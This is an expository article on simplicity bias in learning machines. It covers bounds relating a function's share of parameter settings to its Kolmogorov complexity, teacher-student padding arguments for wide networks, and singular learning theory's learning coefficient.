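In *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026) used a different K' to study cubes that stick together according to rules about their faces. They measured a structure's complexity by the least information needed to specify rules that assemble it, and found that the probability of getting the structure from random rules fell roughly exponentially with K'. A row of four cubes has the same symmetry as a square of four cubes but needs substantially more information.

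Neither measure is Kolmogorov complexity (K). In an online discussion, *parsing chris mingard on neural networks*, one commenter objects that the relevant measure covers only some ways of compressing a function, whereas K covers every computable way. Chris Mingard, who has published on simplicity bias in networks, agrees that K is not the best measure here and says the relationship appears for several practical measures.

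### The usual conditions

Dingle and colleagues list five conditions for simplicity bias:

- The map is simple, so that K(map) is much smaller than the complexity of a typical output.
- There are many more inputs than outputs.
- There are many outputs.
- The map is nonlinear.
- The map does not produce a large fraction of pseudorandom outputs, which have short programs but look random to a compressor.

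Only the first condition is needed to replace K(f|map) with K(f) in the inequality. Nonlinearity matters because a linear map on bit strings gives every reachable output the same number of inputs. Two inputs give the same output exactly when their difference maps to zero, so each reachable output has as many inputs as zero does. The last condition guards against errors in the estimate K'. A pseudorandom output can have both a high probability and a high K', which would put it above the line even though its true complexity is low.

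An experiment with matrices shows why the map has to be simple. Dingle and colleagues filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of 1 and −1, multiplied it by 32-bit inputs, and replaced each number in the result with 1 if it was at least 0 and with 0 otherwise. Specifying the matrix takes 1,024 bits, while each output has only 32. The map was strongly biased, with over half of the inputs mapping to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but an output's probability did not correlate with its complexity.

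They then used 25,000 matrices of size 20 × 20 in which each row repeats the previous one shifted by one place, so the first row determines the rest. Simplicity bias appeared only when the first row was very simple. In a neural network, the weights are inputs to the parameter-function map, so random weights do not make the map complex in this way.

### A bound without a bias

The upper bound can hold even when a machine has no bias towards any function. For example, suppose a machine has 128 one-bit parameters, each storing the output for one of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs. Exactly one setting produces each Boolean function of seven inputs, so every function has a share of 2^(−128). Adding a thousand one-bit parameters that the machine ignores gives each function 2^1,000 settings but leaves the shares unchanged.

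That machine is linear, but some nonlinear maps behave the same way. Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems*, studied the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with μx(1 − x). They recorded 25 steps as a binary string, writing 1 when x was at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When they drew both μ and the starting value at random, with μ between 0 and 4, simple strings were far more probable than complex ones. When they fixed μ at 4, all strings were roughly equally probable, although the map was as simple as before.

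At the other extreme, a machine that computes constant 0 at every setting also satisfies the bound. It is maximally biased towards simplicity, but it learns nothing. For a simple map, the bound implies that any function with a large share is simple, but it doesn't determine how many simple functions have large shares, or which ones.

### Simple functions with tiny shares

NAND and XOR both have a share of zero in the 27-setting threshold unit, but NAND's share is zero only because the grid is coarse. A participant in the discussion with Mingard calculated shares for a unit whose two weights and bias are real numbers drawn uniformly from the same symmetric interval, and found 13/48 for constant 1, 2/48 for OR and 1/48 for AND. Reversing the signs of the weights and bias turns AND into NAND, so NAND's share is also 1/48. XOR's share is still zero. The extension of XOR to more inputs, which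 outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, has a short program for any number of inputs, but a single threshold unit cannot compute it.

Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, report simple outputs with low probability in essentially every map studied for simplicity bias. Incomplete sampling does not explain these outputs, because they also appear when researchers enumerate every input. A compressor that misses patterns does not explain them either, because it would overestimate their complexity and so place them above the upper bound.

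Some of these outputs are rare because of how the particular map works. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) gives the example of a finite-state transducer, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that writes one symbol for each symbol it reads. Fifteen zeros followed by fifteen ones is a simple string, but the machine has to count to fifteen to produce it, and its memory is too small to count far. Alaskandarani and Dingle studied economic time series, marking each value as above (1) or below (0) the series' mean. A run of zeros followed by a run of ones was about a thousand times as common as a run of ones with a single zero in the middle, though both had the same estimated complexity. The first pattern is more common because steady growth produces it, whereas the second needs an isolated collapse.

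Alaskandarani and Dingle also measured how well complexity predicts which of two outputs is more probable. They guessed that the output with the lower K' was more probable, and chose at random when there was a tie. When they drew pairs by feeding random inputs to the transducer, the guess was right 79% of the time. When they drew pairs uniformly from the list of outputs, so that rare outputs counted as much as common ones, it was right 63% of the time, against 50% for chance. In three other maps, accuracy was 78% to 82% for random inputs and 71% to 80% for uniform draws, but the uniform figures are probably too high because the samples missed many rare outputs.

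This weakens the popular explanation that neural networks generalise because they favour simple functions and real-world functions are simple. Alaskandarani and Dingle point out that the simple functions networks favour need not be the simple functions found in the real world. Mingard accepts that the evidence shows only that functions with large shares are simple, and gives the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, as an example of a simple function with a small share. He suggests that this small share could explain why networks struggle to learn the identity function, if training finds functions roughly in proportion to their shares.

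### Many complex functions

Complex functions can together have a large share of the parameter settings even when each has a tiny one. There are at most 2^k programs of k bits, and so up to about 2^k functions of complexity k. If the map is simple, each of these functions has a share of at most about 2^(−k), so their combined share is limited only to about 1, whatever k is. Most of the settings could therefore belong to a million functions with a complexity of 20 bits, or to 2^400 functions with a complexity of 400 bits.

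The Kraft inequality tightens this slightly, since it implies that not every complexity k can have a full 2^k functions. It still doesn't determine which complexities account for most of the share.

In the logistic map, the distribution of complexity depended on the range of μ. With μ between 0 and 4, the average complexity was 3.4 bits, compared with 16.2 bits for random 25-bit strings. With μ between 3 and 4, the average was 10.3 bits, and the total probability at each level of complexity was close to uniform, although individual strings still became less probable as their complexity rose. A random setting of a machine with simplicity bias may therefore compute a complex function, even though any particular complex function is very unlikely.

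### The complexity of the settings

Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis explain part of the gap below the upper bound by looking at the settings as well as the functions. Given the map, we can describe any setting p by naming the function f that it computes and then giving p's position in the list of f's settings. That list has 2^N P(f) entries, so

K(p|map) ≤ K(f|map) + N + log₂ P(f) + c,

where c is again a constant. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the share:

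P(f) ≥ 2^(−K(f|map) − d − c), with d = N − K(p|map).

Here d is the setting's randomness deficit, the number of bits by which we can compress it. If even one setting that computes f is incompressible, its d is about zero and f's share is as large as the upper bound permits, up to a constant factor. If f's share is Δ bits below the upper bound, every setting that computes f must be compressible by about Δ bits.

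Few settings are that compressible, because fewer than 2^(N−Δ+1) strings have a complexity of N − Δ bits or less. All the functions at least Δ bits below the bound therefore have a combined share of at most 2^(−Δ+1), up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, functions ten bits or more below the bound account for at most 0.2% of the settings, and those twenty bits or more below account for at most about two in a million. So the bound can be close for the functions that most settings produce, even if it is far too high for most functions.

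The argument was tested on maps small enough to enumerate. Folding all of the roughly one billion RNA sequences of 15 letters produced only 346 structures. Two of these had the same estimated complexity, but one was about 560 times as probable as the other, a gap of 9.1 bits. The rarer structure contains several isolated bonds, which are hard to form. The most complex sequence that folds into it had an estimated complexity of 8.6 bits, compared with 21.4 bits for the most complex sequence that folds into the more common structure. This difference of 12.8 bits is more than enough to allow for the gap in probability. Accounting for input complexity also improved predictions for the transducer, but helped less for a threshold unit with seven inputs.

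The lower bound is hard to apply to a function chosen in advance, because it requires a parameter setting that computes the function and evidence that this setting is nearly incompressible. No program can certify near-incompressibility in general.

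## Bounding a function's share from below

On a machine with N-bit settings, finding one setting that computes f shows only that f's share is at least 2^(−N). For a network with a million 16-bit parameters, that bound is 2^(−16,000,000), which is too small to be useful. We can get a larger lower bound for a function chosen in advance by describing a family of settings that compute it and counting them. The family doesn't have to include every such setting, because any it omits can only make the true share larger.

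### Padding

The easiest family to count occurs on a universal machine. Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT* considers a plain universal machine that receives programs of exactly N bits, all equally likely. Suppose f has a program of L bits, where L is less than N. We can write this program at the start of the tape and fill the other N − L positions with any bits at all, because the machine never uses them. There are 2^(N − L) ways to do this out of 2^N programs in total, so

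P(f) ≥ 2^(N − L) / 2^N = 2^(−L).

If N is 1,000 and L is 120, at least 2^880 programs compute f, so its share is at least 2^(−120). Raising N to 2,000 increases the minimum number of such programs to 2^1880 but leaves the bound on the share unchanged. Although the prior over programs is uniform, each bit saved in L doubles the guaranteed share. By the mixture inequality, a Bayesian learner with this prior loses at most L bits more than f does.

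The L-bit program has to work whatever bits follow it. Padding breaks a program that relies on a blank after its last bit to mark its end. Such a program can begin with its own length instead, but L in the bound must then include the extra bits, roughly 2 log₂ L.

Padding also depends on how the machine encodes its programs. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of using a description language in which every description ends with a marker, END. Both can express the same functions, but only the first favours simple ones. In the first, a setting is any string of C bits, and the machine ignores everything after the first END. A function with a 20-bit description, marker included, therefore has a share of at least 2^(−20), however large C is. In the second, the settings are the valid descriptions of up to C bits, all equally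 likely. The number of these descriptions grows exponentially with C, so the function's share shrinks towards zero unless many other descriptions give the same function.

The padding argument extends to any machine whose settings are equally likely. If fixing k bits of a setting guarantees that the machine computes f, then P(f) is at least 2^(−k). A parameter with Q equally likely values counts as log₂ Q bits.

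In the 27-setting threshold unit, for example, the unit computes constant 0 whenever w1 = 0 and b = −1, whatever the value of w2. Specifying these two parameters, which have three possible values each, takes 3.17 bits, so the share of constant 0 is at least 1/9. Its true share is 12/27, or 1.17 bits, because nine other settings also compute constant 0, so the bound is loose by two bits.

### Wide networks that copy narrow ones

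Buzaglo and colleagues apply this rule to neural networks. They call a narrow network that produces the labels the teacher, and a wider network that has to learn them the student. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- Both networks are fully connected, have the same number of layers and give one binary output.
- Every weight and bias takes one of Q values, and 0 is among them.
- The activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum, maps 0 to 0.
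- The student is wider than the teacher, and all its settings are equally likely.

To make the student copy the teacher, pick as many neurons in each of its layers as the teacher has there, and give them the teacher's weights and biases. Then set to zero every weight that leads from a surplus neuron to one of the copied neurons. The surplus neurons can now compute anything without affecting the output, so their own incoming weights and biases are free. The fixed parameters are exactly the incoming weights and biases of the copied neurons. If layer l has d_l neurons in the student and d*_l in the teacher, their number is

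M = the sum over layers of d*_l (d_(l−1) + 1),

where d_0 is the number of inputs. The share of the teacher's function is therefore at least Q^(−M).

The number of fixed parameters still grows with the student's width, because each copied neuron needs a zero weight for every surplus neuron in the layer before it. Far fewer parameters need to be fixed if each neuron also has a scale, a parameter that multiplies its weighted sum, as in several common architectures. Setting a surplus neuron's scale and bias to zero makes its output zero, so its outgoing weights are free too. These two fixed parameters replace a separate zero for each copied neuron in the next layer. The number of fixed parameters becomes the sum over layers of d*_l d*_(l−1) + 2d_l, which grows only linearly with the student's width.

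The lower bound on the share leads to a bound on error. Imagine that a learner draws random settings until one fits all the training data. If the teacher's function has share P, a copy of it turns up within about 1/P draws, so the learner effectively chooses from a list of about 1/P functions drawn before it saw the data. A wrong function is unlikely to fit many examples by luck, and the number of examples needed to rule out all the bad functions on a list grows with the logarithm of the list's length. For P below 1/2 and δ below 1/5, Buzaglo and colleagues prove that

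n > [ln(1/P) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

independent examples are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random setting that fits them then errs on less than a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution.

Take a student with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and one output, and a teacher whose hidden layers have 10 neurons each. Let every parameter have 16 possible values, which is 4 bits. For an error below 10% with 95% confidence, the formula gives:

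| Learner | Fixed parameters | Bits | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of the teacher's size | 331 | 1,324 | 9,300 |
| Student with scales | 4,312 | 17,248 | 120,000 |
| Student without scales | 11,221 | 44,884 | 311,000 |
| Student without scales, all parameters counted | 1,023,001 | 4,092,004 | 28 million |

The last row is what we would get by just counting the student's settings. Copying the teacher improves on it by a factor of about 90 without scales and 240 with them.

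Once the data pass the threshold, few of the settings that fit them are bad. In the example with scales, 120,000 examples are enough to keep the fraction of fitting settings that err on at least 10% of inputs to about 0.1%, and 125,000 examples bring it below 10^(−39), except for very unlucky training sets. Gradient descent can still find a bad setting if something about it favours them, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

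Every setting has the same probability, so a learner would gain nothing by looking for the single most probable one. The advantage comes from adding up the probabilities of the settings that compute the same function.

### How narrow can a teacher be?

The theorem's weakest assumption is that a small enough teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to match the error of real image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet-18, with 2-bit weights and an error of 30%, the teacher could have an eighth of the network's channels, or about 241,000 parameters. For ResNet-50, with an error of 25%, it could have a twentieth of the channels, or about 159,000 parameters. They could not check whether such teachers exist, and suggest that ordinary training might fail to find one even if it existed.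 A 241,000-parameter network seems unlikely to label these photographs perfectly when the full ResNet-18 gets 30% of them wrong.

If the teacher can make errors, the bound requires many more examples, because their number grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Coming within ten percentage points of an imperfect teacher's error takes twenty times as many examples as getting below 10% error with a perfect teacher.

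A narrow first layer also restricts the function the teacher can compute. In a fully connected teacher with 1,000 inputs and 50 neurons in its first hidden layer, the output depends on only 50 weighted sums of the inputs, so it cannot change along the other 950 directions. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, largely avoid this problem because their first layer has only a few input channels, such as three for colour.

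A network that fits mislabelled examples cannot agree with the true function everywhere. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) handles this by adding to the teacher a small subnetwork that produces a narrow spike at each mislabelled example. The enlarged teacher fits all the labels and agrees with the true function almost everywhere else, so the copying argument applies to it. The learner doesn't have to find this network, which is used only to show that enough good settings exist.

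If a constant fraction of labels is corrupt, the error bound is roughly that fraction multiplied by the student's width, ignoring logarithmic factors, so with 1% corruption and a width of 100 it is already vacuous. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) had earlier treated noisy labels for networks of binary threshold units. Madhow and Wang also extend the argument to real-valued weights, where exact copies have zero volume, so they have to count approximate copies instead.

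### Emulating a universal machine

A teacher describes a function as a network, and short programs do not always translate into small networks. A program of a few lines can run a loop a million times. An ordinary network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so to imitate the program step by step it would need a separate set of layers for each pass through the loop.

Bushnaq (2025), in *Proof idea*, tries to get a bound in terms of program length by feeding a transformer's output back in as input for many passes. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is a stack of similar blocks. Here, a few blocks emulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, and the others store the program it runs. A uniform prior over the parameters then contains something like a uniform prior over programs, because a shorter program leaves more of the storage blocks free.

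Let q be the number of bits per parameter, E the number of parameters needed to build the emulator, and d the transformer's width, meaning the number of values that each position carries from one block to the next. K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f that runs on the emulated machine within its limits. Bushnaq's bound on a Bayesian learner's excess loss, in bits, is

qE + q(9/2 + 5d/2) K(f) + O(1).

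The same expression bounds −log₂ P(f), and the loss bound follows from this. The first term accounts for the emulator and is the same for every program. The second is proportional to the program's length. At a width of 10 with 16-bit parameters, each program bit adds 16 × 29.5 = 472 bits to the bound. Increasing the width to 1,000 raises this to about 40,000 bits.

If the transformer cannot compute the true function, f can be any program that predicts the data reasonably well within the emulated machine's limits. The learner's total loss then also includes that program's prediction errors.

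A multiplier on program length weakens the lower bound more than an additive constant, which matters less as programs get longer. For a function with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the upper bound on the share is about 2^(−1,000), ignoring the terms for the map and the decoding instructions. At a width of 10, Bushnaq's lower bound is 2^(−472,000), and accounting for the emulator lowers it further. The true share could be almost anywhere between these bounds. The lower bound is still higher for shorter programs, but a learner that relied on it might need hundreds of times as much data as one with a prior over programs.

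In the discussion of the post, Daniel Murfet, who studies Bayesian learning in neural networks, questioned whether complexity entered the argument at all. A uniform prior over network parameters does not explicitly weight hypotheses by 2^(−K), so he expected a loss bound with no particular connection to program length. Bushnaq replied that the connection comes from the spare parameters, just as it comes from the padding on a universal machine. Murfet accepted this but pointed out that it gives only an inequality. Bushnaq agreed, since a transformer may well be able to compute a function with fewer parameters than it would need to emulate a computer running a program for it.

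### Why the multiplier arises

A universal machine never reads the padding after a program, but a neural network uses all its weights on every pass, so spare parameters affect the computation unless something prevents this.

Suppose each program bit is stored in one ReLU neuron, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. In a network of width d, such a neuron has d incoming weights, d outgoing weights and a bias. That makes 2d + 1 parameters, or 21 at a width of 10. Bushnaq's multiplier of 29.5 parameters per bit is somewhat more than one such neuron. Only fixed bits count against the function's share, but storing a program bit this way requires fixing bits in the neuron's other parameters too. The incoming weights determine when the neuron fires and the outgoing weights determine where its signal goes, so wrong values would corrupt the computation.

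When the program is short, some storage neurons hold nothing and must output zero. Bushnaq gives them large negative biases so that their weighted sums never become positive. Their weights can then take almost any value, as long as they don't grow large enough to overcome the bias. The bound puts this restriction into the O(1) term, which is constant in the sense that it doesn't grow with the number of bits per parameter. The term should still grow with the number of spare neurons, since each one is restricted in this way.

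For the multiplier to be one, each program bit would have to fix only one parameter bit, and all other parameter bits would have to be free to take any value without disturbing the emulator. In *Proof idea*, Bushnaq called the storage scheme very inefficient and thought a multiplier of one should be achievable, but had no proof. By the time of Bushnaq's later Goodfire post, attempts to achieve this kept producing multipliers above one.

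### Two conjectures

The invariance theorem allows a learner to switch from one universal machine to another by adding at most the length of an interpreter to its description lengths. Goodfire asks whether the same holds for switching between a universal machine and a neural network, and states two conjectures. Both concern Bayesian learners and allow a small tolerance in the predictions.

Conjecture 1 is that a learner using programs can match a learner using networks, provided it has enough time and memory to simulate them. For any parameter setting, the program learner's loss would exceed the loss of the network with that setting by at most the sum of two terms. The first is the number of bits needed to specify the network's function in parameter space, which is −log₂ of the function's share. The second is the length of a program that simulates the architecture.

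Conjecture 2 is the converse, that a learner using networks can match a learner using programs. For any program within the machine's limits, the network learner's loss would exceed the program's loss by at most the program's length plus a term for emulating the machine in the network.

Bushnaq guesses that something like Conjecture 1 is true, and a simple argument supports this. A program tape can start with a simulator of the network and use the bits after it as the parameters. Random bits then produce random parameters, so each function's share among programs is at least its share in the network, halved for each bit of the simulator. Unlike the earlier derivation of the upper bound, this argument can work under a realistic time limit. A full proof still has to handle rounding of real-valued parameters and inputs.

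Bushnaq thinks Conjecture 2 is probably false in general, because many architectures cannot emulate a universal machine. The post defines a network so broadly that a family of polynomials with adjustable coefficients counts as one, and there is no reason to expect a uniform prior over polynomials to resemble one over programs. The conjecture may still hold for some class of architectures that can emulate a universal machine with limited resources, such as recurrent networks, or transformers that write out intermediate steps and read them back. Bushnaq at first expected this ability to be sufficient, but the multiplier has so far prevented a proof. Either someone will find a better way to store programs, or the architecture needs some further property that nobody has identified.

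### Independent weights in growing networks

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies a transformer that applies a single block repeatedly and stores its weights at a fixed precision. This transformer can emulate any Turing machine, and an appendix gives explicit weights for storing and running a program. So for any computable function, some setting of the weights computes it. This doesn't determine how often randomly drawn weights compute a given function, and Musat's results on that question are mostly negative.

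The theorem concerns a sequence of increasingly large networks. Each network's weights are independent draws from a single distribution, which may change as the networks grow. The theorem's conclusion depends on whether the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit or approaches a finite value.

If the average number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability that the network's weight norm, a measure of the total size of its weights, is below any fixed number falls to zero. Suppose a network has a million weights, each equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. On average 667,000 of them are non-zero, and by the inequality used in the proof, the chance of getting fewer than half that many is at most about six in a million. Small norms matter because Musat proves elsewhere in the paper that the smallest norm with which a network can compute a function closely tracks the function's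 complexity.

If the expected number of non-zero weights approaches a finite value as the network grows, almost every network outputs zero on every input. To produce a non-zero output, a network needs at least one internal value with both a non-zero weight leading into it and a non-zero weight connecting it to the output. Such a pair is rare when a few non-zero weights are scattered at random over a very large network. Its probability is at most the square of the expected number of non-zero weights, divided by the total number of weights. With ten non-zero weights expected among a million, at most one network in 10,000 can produce a non-zero output.

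With independent weights, either almost no network has small weights or almost none produces output. Musat concludes that the link between weight norm and complexity does not easily extend to a link between priors over weights and priors over programs. Giving each function a probability that falls exponentially with the smallest weight norm that can produce it doesn't work either. This norm grows more slowly than complexity by a logarithmic factor, so there are too many complex functions for their probabilities to have a finite sum.

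The padding argument doesn't need small weights, so none of this contradicts it. In Buzaglo and colleagues' construction, most of the student's weights are random and many are large, but they have no effect on the output. A network with a huge norm can therefore compute a simple function. Conversely, a network with few non-zero weights can be very improbable, because under a uniform prior, fixing a weight at zero takes as many bits as fixing it at any other value.

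The theorem does not determine functions' shares when the expected number of non-zero weights is infinite. Such networks have large weights, but they may still give substantial shares to functions with short programs. This case includes any fixed distribution that sometimes produces non-zero weights, such as the uniform priors of Buzaglo and colleagues and of Bushnaq. Musat also leaves for later work any priors that draw the network's size at random.

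The known lower bounds weaken as networks get wider, so they don't settle the open case. Buzaglo and colleagues' count of fixed parameters increases with the student's width, even with scales, and Bushnaq's multiplier increases with d. Both bounds therefore fall to zero for a fixed function as the width goes to infinity, whereas the bound of 2^(−L) on a universal machine does not depend on total program length.

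## Counting when parameters are real numbers

When a network's parameters are real numbers, any region of parameter space contains infinitely many settings, so we measure the volume of the settings that compute a given function instead of counting them. If the initial distribution is uniform over a bounded region, a function's share is the volume of the settings that compute it, divided by the volume of the region. For example, AND's share was 1/48 for the threshold unit with real-valued weights.

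That unit outputs only 0 or 1, and a small change to its weights usually leaves all four outputs the same. Many networks instead output probabilities, which can change with even the smallest change to a weight. For example, a model might have one parameter w, uniform between 0 and 1, and predict a 1 with probability w. Only w = 0.3 gives a probability of exactly 0.3, and a single point has no length, so this function's share is zero. The share is still zero when parameters are redundant. If the model predicts a 1 with probability uv, the settings that give 0.3 form a curve in a square, and a curve has no area.

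A learner doesn't need exactly 0.3, however, because 0.301 predicts almost as well. The useful quantity is therefore a tolerance volume, the volume of settings whose predictions stay within a stated distance of those of a given function. In the one-parameter model, the settings from 0.29 to 0.31 make up 2% of the range, which corresponds to 5.6 bits.

### An error bound with a tolerance

Bushnaq's 2025 post for Goodfire uses tolerance volumes to limit the prediction error of a Bayesian learner. The learner's prior is uniform over a cube in parameter space. A network with setting w gives the label y of an input x the probability f(y|x,w), and labels are 0 or 1. Choose any reference setting w* and any tolerance ε. The tolerance region contains every setting w for which

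|log₂ f(y|x,w) − log₂ f(y|x,w*)| ≤ ε for all possible inputs x and both labels y.

Let C be −log₂ of the region's share of the cube. Then, on any number N of examples,

learner's total loss ≤ reference's total loss + Nε + C.

The proof has four steps:

1. The learner's total loss is −log₂ of the probability that it gives to all N labels together. This probability is the average, over the cube, of the probabilities that the individual settings give to those labels.
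2. Every setting contributes zero or more to the average, so leaving out the settings outside the tolerance region can only lower it.
3. Each setting inside the region gives each label at least 2^(−ε) times the reference's probability, and so gives all N labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the reference's probability.
4. The average is therefore at least 2^(−C) × 2^(−Nε) times the reference's probability. Taking −log₂ gives the bound.

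This is the mixture inequality again, with a region of near-copies in place of a single weighted member.

A smaller tolerance reduces Nε but increases C. Suppose that C = 10 log₂(1/ε) and N = 1,000. A tolerance of 0.1 adds 133 bits to the reference's loss, and a tolerance of 0.001 adds 101. The best tolerance is about 0.014, which adds 76. With a million examples, the best tolerance is a thousand times smaller and adds 175 bits. The best tolerance is proportional to 1/N, and each doubling of N adds 10 bits.

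The third step works for every input, so the proof holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that switches from photographs of animals outdoors to photographs of animals indoors. If the region required closeness only on average over outdoor photographs, it would include settings that label indoor ones quite differently, and the third step could fail on the first indoor photograph. Requiring closeness on every input makes the region smaller and C larger. Goodfire notes that we can leave out inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, which may enlarge the region again.

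The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Suppose C is 5,000 bits and many settings agree on all outdoor photographs but differ on indoor ones. The learner cannot use outdoor photographs to choose among these settings, so however many it has seen, it may still incur thousands of bits of loss after a switch to indoor ones.

### The learning coefficient

The size of C depends on how quickly the tolerance volume shrinks. Two simple losses on the square [−1, 1]² show how much this can vary. The tolerance now limits the average loss over the data distribution, so inputs that never occur in training no longer matter.

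| Tolerance | Share with a² + b² ≤ tolerance | Bits | Share with a²b² ≤ tolerance | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 13.6 | 0.056 | 4.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000008 | 20.3 | 0.0079 | 7.0 |

The first loss is zero only at the centre, and the settings within tolerance form a small disc. The second is zero wherever a or b is zero, so the settings within tolerance form a cross along the two axes. Both models have two parameters, but at a tolerance of 0.0001 the cross has about 700 times the area of the disc.

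For any analytic loss, meaning one that a power series describes near every point, the volume at small tolerances is approximately

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. The disc has λ = 1 and m = 1, while the cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Apart from the slowly changing logarithmic factor, each halving of the tolerance costs λ bits.

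In a regular model, different parameter settings give different predictions, and the loss curves upwards in every direction from its minimum. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2. Neural networks are singular models, in which many settings give the same predictions, and their λ can be far smaller than d/2.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, connects this geometry to Bayesian learning. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state its main formula. After n examples, the learner's total loss is

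n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

The logarithms are natural, and L_n(w₀) is the average loss of the best setting w₀. A setting whose average loss exceeds the best by 1/n adds only one unit to the total loss over n examples, so the relevant tolerance is about 1/n. The volume at that tolerance is roughly n^(−λ), which gives rise to the log n term. The tolerance of 0.0001 in the table corresponds to about 10,000 examples.

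Unlike Goodfire's bound, the formula requires independent examples from one distribution, and it is exact only in the limit of large n. If the model can represent the true distribution, the expected excess loss on a new example is about λ/n, or 0.005 with λ = 50 and n = 10,000 examples.

The formula also applies near each minimum of the loss separately, with a local learning coefficient for each. *Patterning* (2026) explains that when two minima have equal loss, the one with the lower coefficient has the higher posterior probability. If their losses differ, the more probable minimum can change as data accumulate. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but a loss lower by 0.01 per example. The first is more probable up to about 43,000 examples, and the second is more probable after that.

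### Constant terms and log n terms

In the discussion of *Proof idea*, Murfet used the log n term to question how much program length matters. With a countable list of hypotheses weighted by 2^(−K), the complexity of the true hypothesis limits the learner's excess loss for any amount of data. With a continuous family, the prior density at the true parameter values contributes only a constant, while another term grows with log n. For a regular model with 100 parameters and a million examples, the growing term is about 864 bits, and each doubling of the data adds 50 more.

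Murfet concluded that Kolmogorov complexity is central to Solomonoff's theory because the theory uses a countable class of hypotheses. In a singular model, λ depends on the true function, so the leading term already varies with that function. Murfet therefore saw no reason to concentrate on a constant that reflects complexity.

Bushnaq replied that complexity can matter without a specially chosen prior. A short program leaves some of a recurrent network's parameters free, which enlarges the tolerance volume, so program length affects the coefficient of log n.

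Bushnaq's bound for finite precision multiplies program length by q, the number of bits per parameter. Bushnaq expected about half of log n, where n is the number of examples, to replace q when parameters are real numbers, but had not derived this. The substitution is plausible because an ordinary parameter contributes 1/2 to λ, and so takes about 10 bits to specify after a million examples. It would take more than 16 bits only after about four billion examples, so a 16-bit parameter behaves much like a real number until then. The learner's excess loss stops growing when there are far more examples than that, because the parameters have only finitely many settings.

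Troiani and Murfet later put the two kinds of term into one inequality. They proved that, for any suitable computable model and independent data, the Solomonoff prior's total loss is at most

n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

The remainder includes the length of a program that describes the model. This length depends on neither n nor the data.

Their proof constructs a single program that reads random bits and generates data as the Bayesian model would. It starts with the whole parameter space and repeatedly picks a smaller cube inside the current region, with probabilities that follow the prior. By the t-th example, the cube is so small that moving from its centre to any other point in it changes the log probability of an outcome by at most 1/t². The program samples the t-th outcome using the centre's probabilities. These differences add up to at most π²/6 over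 all t, so the program generates any given sequence with a probability within a factor of e^(π²/6), about 5.2, of the Bayesian model's.

This is one of the programs in the Solomonoff prior, so the prior's loss exceeds the model's by at most a constant. The result resembles Goodfire's first conjecture without its limits on time and memory. It doesn't help answer the converse question of whether a network learner can match a learner with a prior over programs.

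### Program length as an upper limit

Murfet and Bushnaq nearly agreed that the learning coefficient is at most the program's length, up to a constant factor and an offset for the emulator. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge had already proved a version of this inequality for a different machine in *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021).

A Turing machine's code is a table with one entry for each combination of a state and a symbol. The entry specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter and which way to move. Clift and colleagues replaced these definite instructions with probabilities, and the machine draws at random whenever it consults an entry. With M states and N symbols, the table has MN entries, each with M + N free parameters. Their theorem gives

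λ ≤ ½ (M + N) c,

where c is the smallest product of states used and symbols used for any ordinary Turing machine that computes the function. The right-hand side is half the number of parameters in the entries that such a machine needs. The machine never consults the other entries, so their parameters can take any values.

One of their test problems was to accept a string if it contains an A and reject it otherwise. The machine had two states and three symbols, which gave it 30 parameters. A regular model of that size would have λ = 15. They found a 14-dimensional family of settings that all solve the problem, which implies λ ≤ 8. Their sampling estimates ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, with standard deviations of up to 3.5.

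The coefficient can be lower than a program's length would suggest, because it also depends on how the program uses each state and symbol. Error correction can lower it, for example when a program stores an instruction twice and fails only if both copies are wrong. If a and b are the errors in the two copies, the loss behaves like a²b² instead of a² + b², and the two parameters together contribute 1/2 to λ instead of 1. In a network, one real-valued parameter could in principle also store many program bits. Bushnaq was unsure whether a working construction could exploit either possibility.

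### Testing the coefficient by compression

If a network's local learning coefficient is large, its loss should rise sooner when we round its parameters. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, made this prediction quantitative. Rounding d parameters to a grid with spacing h confines them to a cell of volume about h^d. If that volume may be no larger than the tolerance volume, which is about ε^λ, the number of bits needed per parameter is

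(λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

They call the argument informal because a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside a long, thin tolerance region. They also prove more rigorously that, when the model can represent the true distribution, some two-part code exceeds the ideal code length by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded remainder. This code gives shorter codewords to distributions with larger tolerance volumes.

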